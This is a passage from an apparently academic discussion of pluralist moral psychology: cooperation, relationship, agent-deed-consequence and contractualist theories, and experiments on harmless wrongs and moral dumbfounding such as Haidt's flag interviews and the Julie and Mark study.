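One can doubt that there are five moral foundations without concluding that morality is all about harm. Several psychologists recognise more than one kind of moral concern but derive these concerns from something else, such as the problems that cooperation poses or the kinds of relationship people form.

### Seven problems of cooperation

Morality as cooperation starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which the best choice for each party depends on what the others do. In a non-zero-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss. Both can gain or both can lose, so they have a reason to cooperate. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that humans have long faced several distinct problems of this kind, and that morality is the collection of solutions that evolution and culture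 produced.

| Domain | Problem | What people should therefore count as good |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources among relatives | Caring for children, helping relatives, avoiding incest |
| Group | Coordinating when everyone gains from acting together | Joining in, favouring one's own group, adopting local conventions |
| Reciprocity | Exchanging favours when a free rider could take without giving | Trust, gratitude, revenge, making amends |
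| Heroism | Settling a conflict by displaying strength instead of fighting | Bravery, fortitude, skill, wit |
| Deference | Settling the same conflict from the weaker side | Humility, obedience, respect |
| Fairness | Dividing something that both sides want | Equal shares, taking turns, compromise |
| Property | Deciding who keeps something that both sides want | Leaving alone what somebody already has |

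Property is a good one to work through, because it looks least like cooperation. Suppose that two herders arrive at a well worth 40 to whoever controls it. Each can fight for it or give way. They are equally strong, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 100, so a fight gives each of them an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, which averages −30. If neither will fight, they share the well and get 20 each. (The first number in each cell is the first herder's payoff.)

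| | Second herder fights | Second herder gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First herder fights | −30, −30 | 40, 0 |
| First herder gives way | 0, 40 | 20, 20 |

A population of herders who all give way won't last, because a single fighter would take every well. A population of fighters won't last either, because giving way at least avoids injury. The two types balance when 40 per cent of herders fight, and everyone then averages 12.

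Now suppose that herders adopt the rule of fighting if they reached the well first and giving way if they didn't. Two herders who follow it never fight, and if each arrives first half the time, each averages 20. Against people who follow the rule, somebody who always fights averages only 5, and somebody who always gives way averages 10. Nobody gains by dropping the rule, so it can last without police.

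The opposite rule, which gives the well to the later arrival, would score just as high in this table. The game therefore explains why herders need some convention about who yields, but not why people nearly everywhere favour whoever arrived first.

### Curry's case against the list

Oliver Scott Curry makes the case against moral foundations theory most fully in *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, published in Behavioral Scientist. His main complaint is that Haidt and his colleagues describe morality as what makes cooperative social life possible, but did not derive their list of foundations from any theory of cooperation. He thinks this led them to omit some domains, combine others, and include two that don't belong.

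Foundation theorists put reciprocity and fairness under one heading, which is the clearest case of running separate domains together. Reciprocity solves the problem of the free rider, who does best in a single exchange by accepting a favour and never returning it. People can deter free riders by cooperating only with those who cooperate back. Fairness solves a bargaining problem, in which two people have something to divide and both lose if they can't agree. Curry says that the foundation theorists' questionnaire has no items on reciprocity. Property appears in it only in an item about inheritance. The theory also has no foundation for bravery and treats family as just another group.

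Curry would also remove care and purity. He considers care too general, since people look after children, friends and strangers for different evolutionary reasons. As for purity, he argues that avoiding germs is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators.

Some of Curry's criticism is about labels, since Graham and colleagues already include kinship and reciprocity in their evolutionary account of care and fairness. The omission of bravery and property is harder to defend, though foundation theorists have considered ownership as a candidate foundation. Purity's lack of a link to cooperation doesn't disqualify it as a foundation, because the theorists' criteria accept any evolutionary advantage. Curry's objection to purity therefore works only for someone who already accepts that morality is cooperation.

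His critics dispute this. Records from 60 societies suggest that people value all seven kinds of cooperation, but Paul Bloom points out in a comment published with the 2019 paper that Curry also has to show that people don't moralise anything else. Bloom offers sex and the treatment of the dead as counterexamples. People outraged by a man caught having sex with a pig are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the Indian taboo on killing cows, which they say has starved both people and cattle, and the ban on selling kidneys, which blocks exchanges that would benefit both sides.

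Curry and his co-authors have an answer to each. Bestiality may be shameful because it suggests that a man can't attract a mate. Cows may be sacred because Hindus see them as family, markers of group identity, deserving of gratitude, or signs of wealth. Any of these could be true, but four explanations of one taboo, all offered after the critics raised it, suggest that "cooperation" can be stretched as easily as "harm". Curry and his co-authors accept that it remains to be seen whether the theory covers all moral phenomena. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab* still lists extending it to "as yet unexplained moral values" as an open question.

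Bloom also objects that this isn't a psychological theory, since it explains what moral rules are for but not how people reach a judgement. The authors reply that it makes psychological predictions, for instance that a person's concern for family and concern for property can vary independently. That seems fair, but the theory is compatible with many accounts of what goes on in an observer's head.

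### Right in one relationship, wrong in another

Alan Fiske's four models of social relationships influenced Haidt, and Fiske later helped build a rival moral theory on them. In *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, Rai and Fiske (2011) attach a moral motive to each model and argue that people judge acts by what the relationship requires.

*Unity* belongs to communal sharing, where members of a group such as a family or regiment treat one another as the same in some way that matters. They give according to need and don't track who gave what. *Hierarchy* belongs to authority ranking, where subordinates owe obedience and superiors owe guidance and protection. *Equality* belongs to equality matching and requires people to return both benefits and injuries in kind. *Proportionality* belongs to market pricing and requires rewards and punishments to be in proportion to what people contributed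 or did.

Fiske thinks the four models correspond to the four standard scales of measurement. In communal sharing, only group membership matters. In authority ranking the order of people matters, in equality matching the size of the difference between them, and in market pricing the ratio. This correspondence gives the list a more principled basis than a survey of five books and articles, though it doesn't prove that the mind uses only these four models.

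Rai and Fiske's distinctive claim is that no act is right or wrong apart from a relationship. They cite a study by Clark and Waddell in which people who expected an exchange relationship felt exploited when a partner did not offer to repay a favour, while people who expected a communal relationship did not. Rai and Fiske would go further and say that keeping track of who owes what among close friends is itself wrong.

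Rai and Fiske apply the same reasoning to violence. In another experiment, participants condoned the beating of a seventeenth-century sailor for insubordination when they understood it as accepted practice at sea. Rai and Fiske begin their paper with a much harder case. After a man kidnapped and raped Zahra al-Azzo, her brother stabbed her to death, and her family celebrated the killing. Rai and Fiske argue that the family acted from a moral motive, unity, because its members felt that the rape had defiled them all. They say explicitly that explaining such acts does not mean condoning them.

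One worry is that the theory could explain anything. A psychologist could attribute approval of a beating to hierarchy and condemnation of it to unity. Rai and Fiske reduce this worry by describing what sets up each relationship, independently of the judgements that follow. Touch and moving in step create communal sharing, height and size signal authority, flipping a coin establishes equality, and money brings in market pricing. In an experiment by Heyman and Ariely, people who were offered a small payment for a task put in less effort than people who were offered nothing. Rai and Fiske take this as a sign that money had changed the relationship. Most of their evidence similarly comes from reinterpreting studies that other researchers ran for other reasons, and they say in several places that further experiments are needed.

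### Agent, deed and consequence

The agent-deed-consequence model of Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine divides moral judgement into evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed itself, and the consequences. Each evaluation is quick and mostly unconscious, and the observer combines them into one verdict. Dubljević and Racine think this explains why rival philosophies all have some appeal. Virtue ethics systematises intuitions about the agent, deontology those about the deed, and consequentialism those about the consequences.

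In the model's notation, a good person (A+) who does something bad (D−) with a good result (C+) can still earn a positive moral judgement (MJ+). The first direct test of the model did not support the rule this example could suggest, that two good components outweigh a bad one.

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) asked 525 online participants about a man who steps on a bloody needle and learns that he may have syphilis. In the eight versions of the story, he has been loyal or unfaithful to his wife, he tells her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lies, and two weeks later either he turns out to be healthy or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. Every participant read all eight versions and rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable his behaviour was.

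All three components affected the rating. Telling the truth raised it by about 4.4 points, loyalty by 1.9 and a good outcome by 0.5. The fitted model that allows for interactions predicts a rating of about 4, below the middle of the scale, for a loyal husband who lies and turns out healthy, and about 6 for an unfaithful husband who tells the truth and turns out ill. Honesty therefore outweighed the other two components together, whereas a simple majority vote would have ranked the loyal husband higher.

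The deed may have had the largest effect partly because participants were asked how acceptable "what the man did" was. Whether the needle infected him was also a matter of luck, so participants had some reason to ignore the outcome. In a second experiment, the researchers added a scenario about a hijacked aeroplane, where the outcome was life or death, and found that the components varied in strength. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a later test with a teamwork scenario, again found that the deed had the largest effect.

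The model is pluralist in a different sense from the others, because it lists parts of a situation and leaves open which concerns are moral. It doesn't explain why lying counts as a bad deed. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* attributes this to shared social conventions that people absorb as they grow up. A foundation theorist could instead appeal to betrayal or impurity, and a harm theorist to damage to a victim.

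### What the parties would agree to

Contractualists hold that people should act on principles that everyone affected could agree to. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out that psychologists had built theories of judgement around rules and around outcomes, but had almost ignored agreement. Sydney Levine and her colleagues think that the purpose of following rules and weighing outcomes is to reach agreement.

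In resource-rational contractualism, the ideal is for everyone whom a decision affects to negotiate with full information and unlimited time. This is hardly ever possible, so people use methods that approximate the result with less effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises these methods before making a proposal about machines. The most demanding is virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines what each party would say and where they would settle. Universalisation is more abstract, and involves asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act in the same way. Picking one flower in a public park does no visible damage, but if everyone felt free to do it, there would be no flowers left. The easiest method is to apply an existing rule, which the theory treats as a stored result of earlier bargaining.

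Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of an agreement by the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together what each party gains compared with having no agreement:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ

Suppose two flatmates are arranging quiet hours. One plan gives them gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 9. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero. Ranking plans by their product therefore gives some weight to how the benefits are shared, without adding fairness as a separate value.

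The same formula can show when a rule is good enough. Suppose the usual rule in shared flats would give gains of 6 and 2, a product of 12, and following it takes 1 unit of effort. Thinking the matter through would lead to the better plan, with a product of 16, but would take 6 units. After subtracting effort, the rule wins by 11 to 10. If twice as much were at stake for both flatmates, each product would be four times as large, and thinking it through would win by 58 to 47. On this theory, people should be quick to use rules in small matters and more willing to reopen them in large or unusual ones.

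Levine and colleagues say that experiments show people using a range of these methods, but they say only that the methods "may be" an efficient use of effort. This caution is sensible, because following a rule, weighing outcomes and imagining a negotiation all count as approximations to agreement, so almost any judgement will fit the theory. The theory becomes testable when somebody predicts which method people will use in which case.

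### Conflicts between concerns

| Account | What is basic | How people settle a conflict | The robot and the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality as cooperation | Problems of cooperation | The larger cooperative gain comes first. | Loyalty to the group counts against the act, and the owner's property right in its favour. |
| Relationship regulation | Kinds of relationship | It depends on which relationship they think applies. | It is wrong to people who identify with the nation. |
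| Agent-deed-consequence | Evaluations of person, act and outcome | They weigh the three, and the weights vary with the case. | It is wrong if the deed itself seems bad enough to outweigh a harmless outcome. |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Agreement for mutual benefit | They estimate what the parties would accept, or apply a rule. | It depends on whether they apply the rule about flags or reconsider it. |

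Curry and colleagues deal with conflicts in a footnote. They hold that people condemn cooperation only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank, and that for the same reason people will approve of an employee who disobeys the boss to report a crime. These cases are easy, but Curry's earlier chapter *Morality as cooperation* opens with a harder one, in which a son's country is under attack and his mother is seriously ill. More people benefit from national defence than from a son caring for his mother, but it isn't obvious that this makes defence the larger form of cooperation, and the theory has no unit for comparing the two.

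Smith and Kurzban press this point with the trolley problem, in which people refuse to sacrifice one person to save five. Curry and colleagues reply that evolved morality should consist of conditional rules, not open-ended calculations of benefit. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the footnote, because someone following a rule isn't comparing the sizes of two cooperative gains.

Rai and Fiske think the four motives are often incommensurable, so an act can be fair by one and unfair by another, with no neutral way to decide. They cite a company in which white men, African Americans and women each used a different relational model to argue about promotions. The employees could have agreed on all the facts and still disagreed about who deserved to be promoted. This may accurately describe many disputes, but it does little to help anyone who has to decide whom to promote.

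### The flag in private

Rai and Fiske discuss an almost identical case, washing a toilet with a national flag, which foundation theorists had used as an example of impurity. Rai and Fiske reply that a flag stands for a group that matters to people, and predict that those who identify strongly with their nation will condemn the act more harshly. They conclude that loyalty and purity are two forms of one motive, unity. The prediction is easy to test, but the result alone can't show which theory is right, because foundation theorists also expect people with strong national loyalties to object. But if the robot is its owner's subordinate, the motive of hierarchy gives it a moral reason to follow the order.

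Curry and colleagues list badges of membership among the devices that help groups to coordinate, and a flag is such a badge, though they don't mention flags. But using one to clean a bathroom in private doesn't harm anyone's coordination. To explain why people condemn it, a defender of the theory would have to treat the condemnation as a by-product of a rule that is useful in public, or suppose that observers take the owner's behaviour as a sign of an unreliable ally.

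For a contractualist, the private setting matters even more. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adopts Thomas Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which the only reasons that count are those that concern the interests of the individuals affected, so an insult to the flag itself doesn't count. A listener who works out what fellow citizens could object to should therefore find little wrong, whereas one who applies the familiar rule about respecting the flag will condemn the owner at once. If Levine and colleagues are right, some people who condemn the act at first should relent when they have time and a reason to think about it.

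### How much a harm theorist could absorb

Dyadic morality can accommodate most of Curry's list fairly easily, because neglect, betrayal and theft all have victims. Curry and colleagues insist that harm is not basic, since people condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and are indifferent to harm in fair competition. Gray's group could reply by appealing to moral typecasting, in which people who approve of a punishment see the person punished as a villain, and so as less of a victim. Bloom, who is not a proponent of dyadic morality, also suspects that hitting people is closer to the core of morality than bravery or property is. The positive side of the list is harder for a harm theorist to explain. Curry counts skill and wit among the heroic virtues, and a person can lack them without anyone suffering.

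In *Moral psychology and the unity of morality*, Quigley (2015) argues that norms of loyalty, authority and purity matter morally only because they tend to promote welfare, especially by preventing harm, and that even conservatives are implicitly committed to this view. If he is right, preventing harm could justify a rule about flags even when nobody sees a victim in the particular case. This would help a philosopher who wants to unify morality more than it would help Gray's group, whose claim is about what observers perceive.

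Relationship regulation is harder to explain in terms of harm. Rai and Fiske cite an ethnographer's report from the 1950s that Hopi children were allowed to capture birds and hurt them, and that the adults knew the birds were suffering but were unconcerned. The children were intentional agents damaging a suffering patient, yet the adults did not condemn them. A harm theorist can point out that dyadic morality also requires a broken norm, and that the Hopi had no norm against this. But then the missing norm explains the adults' reaction, and Rai and Fiske have a theory of where such norms come from, while Gray's group mostly takes them as given.

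The agent-deed-consequence model overlaps with the dyad, since intention belongs to the agent and suffering to the consequences. The man's lie made a large difference to participants' judgements even when the outcome stayed the same. A harm theorist could still explain this, because lying to a wife about an infectious disease puts her at risk even if everyone turns out to be healthy. Dubljević and colleagues didn't ask participants how much harm they saw in the lie, so their results can't show whether the deed affects moral judgement apart from perceived harm.

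The contractualist account includes cases that are harder to explain by harm. A person who picks one flower does no noticeable damage, and a flatmate who gains 1 while the other gains 9 is still better off than before. Gray's group could reply that observers see the public as the victim in the first case and the poorer flatmate as deprived in the second. The first reply is weaker, because the harm would occur only if everyone picked flowers, and the observer knows that this isn't happening.

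## Experiments on acts that seem to harm nobody

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States about a woman who finds an old national flag in her closet, cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags. They wanted to know who would call this morally wrong, and whether those people thought it hurt anyone.

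Shweder had already found that people in Bhubaneswar moralise rules about food and clothing that Americans regard as custom. Turiel and his colleagues objected that the two groups weren't judging the same acts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore thought the act harmed someone, while Americans saw no harm in it. To address this objection, Haidt and colleagues asked every participant directly about harm.

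### Five stories in three cities

The interviews took place in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city the researchers interviewed 60 people of high socioeconomic status and 60 of low status. Half of each group were adults aged 19 to 26, and half were children aged 10 to 12. The better-off adults were university students, while the poorer adults included passers-by outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, night-school pupils in Recife, and maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre.

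Besides the story about the flag, participants heard about a son who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister who secretly kiss each other passionately. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it. The stories included some ordinary offences for comparison, such as a girl pushing a boy off a swing and a boy ignoring his school's uniform rule.

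After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether it would bother the participant to see it, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person who did it. The interviewer also described two foreign countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did, and asked whether either custom was bad. Participants who called one of the customs bad were treating the act as wrong everywhere, which is the criterion psychologists usually use to separate moral rules from conventions.

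The table gives the adults' answers as percentages. The last column excludes responses in which the participant saw any harm in the act or would not have been bothered by it.

| Adults | Flag: stop or punish her | Flag: wrong everywhere | All five stories: wrong everywhere | The same, if harmless and bothersome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 63 | 50 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, high status | 23 | 24 | 26 | 33 |
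| Porto Alegre, low status | 53 | 67 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 17 | 13 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, low status | 50 | 50 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, high status | 0 | 3 | 14 | 10 |

Class mattered more than country in most comparisons. The Philadelphia students' moral judgements were closer to those of students in Brazil than to those of people from a different class living nearby. Psychologists who study only students could easily conclude that people everywhere base their moral judgements on harm.

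Few participants saw a victim in the flag story. Eight per cent of adults thought the woman might suffer, mostly from guilt, and 12 per cent named somebody or something else, usually "the country". A few said the flag itself was the victim. Across all five stories, adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13 per cent of cases. The last column of the table matters most to the dispute because it shows that many people still condemned acts they had just described as harmless.

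Haidt and colleagues also checked whether harm or offence better predicted a participant's verdict. Four groups mostly took a permissive view (the students in all three cities and the better-off Philadelphia children), seven mostly moralised the acts, and one split almost evenly. In the four permissive groups, participants' answers about harm matched their answers about universal wrongness in 66 per cent of cases, and their answers about being bothered did so in 55 per cent. In the seven moralising groups, the figures were 56 per cent for harm and 70 per cent for being bothered. Two coin tosses would match half the time, so in these seven groups answers about harm were a rather weak guide to what participants would condemn.

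This is strong evidence against the view that people condemn only what they would say is harmful, but weaker evidence against dyadic morality. The interviewers asked "Is anyone hurt?" after participants had already given a verdict and a reason, and someone who thinks that the woman has weakened the nation very slightly might well answer no. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) deny that there are *intuitive* harmless wrongs, so their theory allows people to decide on reflection that nobody suffered. But anyone who discounts considered denials of harm on these grounds should also discount considered reports of harm that support the theory.

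One detail does favour the harm account. The kissing story was the only one in which most adults saw potential harm, to the siblings or their parents, and the only one in which most Philadelphia students wanted somebody to intervene.

The children's results are harder to interpret. Children moralised the acts more often than adults did, although they were no more likely to see victims. However, 87 per cent of the poorer children in Recife thought that ignoring a school uniform rule was wrong everywhere, so they may have been condemning everything. The poorer adults in Recife were more selective, as only 40 per cent of them took that view of the uniform rule, against 70 per cent for the offensive stories. Class also coincided with race in Philadelphia, where all the better-off participants were White and all the poorer ones Black, but in Porto Alegre everybody was White and the gap between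 classes was still large.

### Julie and Mark

One child who condemned the woman with the flag hesitantly suggested that the rags might clog the drain. Haidt thought answers like this were a sign that the judgement came before the reason, and he designed a study to show this. He calls it moral dumbfounding when people stubbornly keep to a moral judgement that they can't support with reasons.

The best-known story in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college. They decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer asked participants whether this was OK and then argued with anyone who said no, reminding those who mentioned inbreeding about the contraception and those who mentioned emotional damage that the siblings had suffered none.

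The share of participants who thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose only from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. Twenty-three participants said at some point that they thought the act was wrong but could not explain why. Only two said this about a control story, Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. This difference makes it less likely that the interviewer's arguing alone had left people unable to explain their judgement.

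Haidt explains this with his intuitionist model, in which a flash of revulsion at incest produces the verdict. In a second experiment, his group gave participants another mental task during the interview. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, this made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. McHugh and colleagues found further evidence of such an effect in 2023. If reasoning produced the verdict, one would expect interfering with reasoning to change it.

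Even if Haidt is right about this, it doesn't follow that several separate concerns underlie moral judgement. People might perceive harm intuitively and be unable to describe it, just as they can recognise a face without being able to say how. Dumbfounding therefore supports intuitionism directly, but supports pluralism only if the participants really believed that nobody had suffered.

The evidence was also thin for such an influential finding. *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Limerick, pointed out that the direct evidence for the effect came from this single study of about thirty participants.

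### Participants who do not believe the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, introduce their criticism with an example. Bernie offers his colleague Cassie a tin of tuna, which she refuses because it has no dolphin-free label. He explains that dolphins don't associate with this species of tuna, but she still refuses. Cassie is being unreasonable only if she believes him and has no other objection, and she may doubt his research or have a rule against accepting presents at work. Similarly, someone who still condemns Julie and Mark is dumbfounded only if they accept that the sex was harmless and have no other reason to object to it.

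In their first study, Royzman and colleagues had 24 undergraduates read the story during a break in a psychology class. The students rated, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings would keep their secret, that they would never do it again, that their relationship would not suffer, and that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. They were not asked for a moral verdict. The students were largely willing to believe that the siblings would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that the act was harmless.

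There is good reason to expect this, because people find it hard to set aside what they already believe, even when an experimenter tells them to. In an experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, participants read cases that seemed to show a link between taking risks and succeeding as a firefighter. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but most went on judging as if the link were real. Beliefs about incest are much older and stronger than beliefs about firefighters. An interviewer who keeps repeating that no harm was done may therefore stop participants from mentioning harm without changing their minds, since it seems rude or obtuse to keep raising a point the person in charge has dismissed.

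In the later studies, Royzman and colleagues got participants to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, including admitting to it. These participants still had reasons that the interviewer's arguments had not addressed, and they later retracted the admission. After the researchers accounted for participants' moral standards and beliefs about harm, their estimate of how many were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

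An estimate that low depends partly on what counts as a reason. Some people say that incest is "inherently wrong", or that one isn't supposed to have sex with a relative. Haidt's group would treat "it's just wrong" as an unsupported declaration, but a deontologist would see it as a principle. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also defend the participants. A participant may have had a principle in mind and assumed that the interviewer wanted more than a statement of it. "OK" is also vague, so a participant could decline to call an act OK only because it was foolish.

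This only partly supports Gray's group. Royzman and colleagues argue that people have reasons for their moral judgements, but many of the reasons they list are not about harm. Participants in their earlier studies cited the incest taboo and called the siblings impulsive or irresponsible. If people condemn Julie and Mark on such grounds, they are not dumbfounded, but their judgements are still consistent with pluralism.

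An earlier study by Royzman's group, from 2009, gives the harm account more support. The researchers found no significant link between how easily participants were disgusted in general and how strongly they moralised the siblings' behaviour. Perceived harm did predict moralising, even after the researchers controlled for disgust sensitivity, sex, age and whether participants had siblings. The comparison was a little unfair to Haidt, though, because it used a general tendency to feel disgust rather than disgust at this story.

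Reflection also seems to matter. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin's *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports a study in which American adults took a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that looks obvious but is wrong. They also judged which acts would be wrong whatever society thought of them. Some of the acts, such as fraud and theft, hurt others. The researchers classed others as harmless, including wearing pyjamas to work and consensual sex between adult siblings. People who scored higher on the test tended to be more selective about which acts they moralised. A foundation theorist could say that reflective people override their first reaction, while a harm theorist could say that reflection persuades them that nobody suffers. More recent work has turned to differences in belief. Henderson's *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*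 (2024) examines the role of religion in the effect.

### Victims at first glance

If talk of harm is an afterthought, people should need time to produce it. Gray, Schein and Ward tested this in 2014 and reported that people see victims in supposedly harmless acts even when they have to answer quickly. They concluded that harmless wrongs are largely a myth, because the people judging these acts saw harm in them even though researchers had called them harmless.

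This is a better test than asking participants to explain their judgements without time pressure, and it counts against the idea that people always invent victims deliberately to defend judgements they have already made. It doesn't show that they perceive a victim before judging an act wrong. They could judge the act wrong and supply a victim within the same second. Foundation theorists already accept dyadic completion, so they can accept this result too.

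A sincere belief that an act is harmful doesn't show whether the belief or the condemnation came first, either. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, the harm theorists describe an email from a Southern Baptist preacher, who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. There is no reason to doubt him, but someone who came to believe in the harm because they already condemned gay marriage would have written the same email.

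This result is also in some tension with the Brazilian interviews, in which adults named no victim of any kind in 62 per cent of cases. Both findings could be right if people perceive harm quickly but withdraw the claim when an interviewer asks who was hurt and how. But it would then be odd that so many of them still condemned the act.

### Intent, and how researchers choose their stories

Another way to test for separate moral concerns is to see whether people judge them differently. Suppose that a cook unknowingly serves a guest something that makes him ill, and that a brother and sister marry without knowing they are related. Most people would readily excuse the cook, but some would still feel that the marriage was wrong. In 2011 Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that intent matters less when people judge violations of purity than when they judge harm.

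The lecture slides *Moral Pluralism* quote a later summary of this research by Dungan, Chakroff and Young, which adds two differences. People are more likely to explain an impure act by what the person is like than by the situation, and such acts strongly affect how they judge the person's character. These three differences would be surprising if people understood both kinds of wrong through a single template.

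Gray and Keeney objected in 2015 that the comparison was unfair, because the purity stories researchers use are stranger and less serious than the harm stories. This is a problem of scenario sampling, in which researchers use a few stories to represent a whole category and mistake whatever else those stories have in common for a feature of the category. If a researcher compares murder with eating a dead pet and finds that intent matters more for murder, the reason could be that murder is a harm, but it could also be that murder is far worse, or that few readers have ever thought about eating a pet. Adding participants won't help, since they all read the same unrepresentative stories.

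The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia are open to the same objection. Among adults, 40 per cent said it would bother them to see the woman with the flag, compared with 79 per cent for the man with the chicken. An average over five such stories is weak evidence about impurity or disrespect in general, and replacing two of them could change it a good deal.

Chakroff, Russell, Piazza and Young answered part of the objection in 2017 by matching harmful and impure acts for weirdness. One of the harmful acts was hitting someone over the head with a textbook, and one of the impure acts was sucking your sister's fingers one by one. Participants still formed different expectations about how people who committed each kind of act would behave in future, so weirdness can't explain every difference between harm and purity. But the study measured expectations about people, which leaves open whether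 intent would still matter less for purity if the acts were equally weird and serious.

Jesse Graham published a reply to Gray and Keeney. In a later SPSP article, he, Haidt and Ditto argue that the experiments in some papers, including Gray and Keeney's, test only the weaker claim about harm. They have a point. Showing that earlier researchers chose bad purity stories removes one argument for a separate purity mechanism, but it doesn't show that judgements of purity are really judgements of harm.

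In a 2023 review, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray and three colleagues go further and argue that researchers have used "purity" for so many different things, from religious observance to avoiding disgusting food, that the word doesn't pick out a single moral domain. This variety is a problem for anyone who thinks purity is one evolved mechanism, but less of a problem for a pluralist who thinks that there are several concerns besides harm and that psychologists have not yet sorted them properly.

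Kollareth and colleagues also argued in 2023 that there is no purity domain. They found that people don't report feeling "grossed out" by impure acts that pose no risk to health, such as spending a day in a sweater that once belonged to Hitler. *Moral Pluralism* questions the method because it relies on people's reports of their feelings.

Critics of the harm account have also looked for judgements that a dyad can't explain. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, admire the account's simplicity but suggest that it may not be sufficient to explain several documented features of moral judgement. The findings about character are a good candidate for something it can't fully explain.

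### Injustice as a rival to harm

Most of these experiments compare harm with purity, which makes harm look like the natural choice for a single basic concern. In 2019, Jared Piazza and his colleagues proposed instead that people may object to unjust suffering. Pain and suffering can't be enough to make an act seem wrong, since dentists cause both and few people condemn them. Haidt and colleagues had made the same point in 1993, with initiation rites and justified punishment as further examples.

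Piazza's group therefore asked participants how unjust an act was as well as how harmful, which many earlier studies had not done. Because unjust acts usually hurt someone, harm ratings will predict condemnation in a study that leaves out injustice, even if injustice is what people are responding to. The group found that perceptions of injustice were strongly relevant to judgements of wrongdoing. In the later studies, perceptions of impurity and of disrespect for authority also contributed substantially, which counts against replacing an account based only on harm with one based only on injustice.

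Harm theorists can reply that pain alone is not enough on their account either, since the act must also break a norm, and a dentist who causes pain breaks none. But a broken norm plus a victim is close to what most people would call an injustice, so the two accounts may differ less than their names suggest. They make different predictions when an act is unfair but leaves nobody worse off. Suppose a teacher gives two identical essays different marks, which count for nothing and which the pupils never see. If people condemn the teacher and sincerely deny that anyone suffered, that favours the injustice account.

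### Which comes first

Nearly all the evidence for the harm account includes a correlation between how harmful people find an act and how wrong they find it. An invented example shows why this isn't enough. Suppose that 100 people hear about the household robot and the flag, and answer as follows:

| | See a victim | See no victim |
|---|---|---|
| Call it wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Do not call it wrong | 10 | 40 |

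The two answers agree for 80 of the 100 people. One would expect this if seeing a victim made people condemn the act, if condemning the act made them see a victim, or if a flash of disgust caused both.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only one belief. Suppose she convinces the 50 people who see a victim that there isn't one. If perceived harm caused the condemnation, about one in five of them should now condemn the act, the same rate as among those who never saw a victim. The total who call it wrong would fall from 50 to 20. If the condemnation came first, the total would stay at 50.

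She could also do the reverse and convince the 50 who condemn the act that it is permissible, without telling them anything about its effects. If condemnation leads people to see victims, the number who see one should fall from 50 to 20. Both sides expect this fall, so only the first experiment can decide between their theories. Gray's group thinks that judgements of harm and wrongness influence each other, and Haidt and colleagues also suggested in 1993 that the link runs both ways, because "moral condemnation may sometimes cause an ex post facto appraisal" of harm.

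The interviews about Julie and Mark were, in effect, an attempt at the first experiment. The interviewer tried to convince participants that the act was harmless, and condemnation fell only from 80 to 68 per cent. This would be strong evidence against the harm account if the participants had been convinced, but the later credulity study suggests that many people are not. A good version would have to measure belief in the harm privately, before and after the interview, and analyse separately those who changed their minds. It would also have to check whether participants had thought of new victims, such as the siblings' parents.

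The experiment with invented verbs, described earlier, avoids the problem of participants' existing beliefs, but it left open whether a victim is necessary for condemnation. Testing this would require acts that are new to participants but still break a norm and feel unpleasant, and varying only whether there is a victim. If participants condemned the victimless versions nearly as strongly as the others, that would be strong evidence against dyadic morality.

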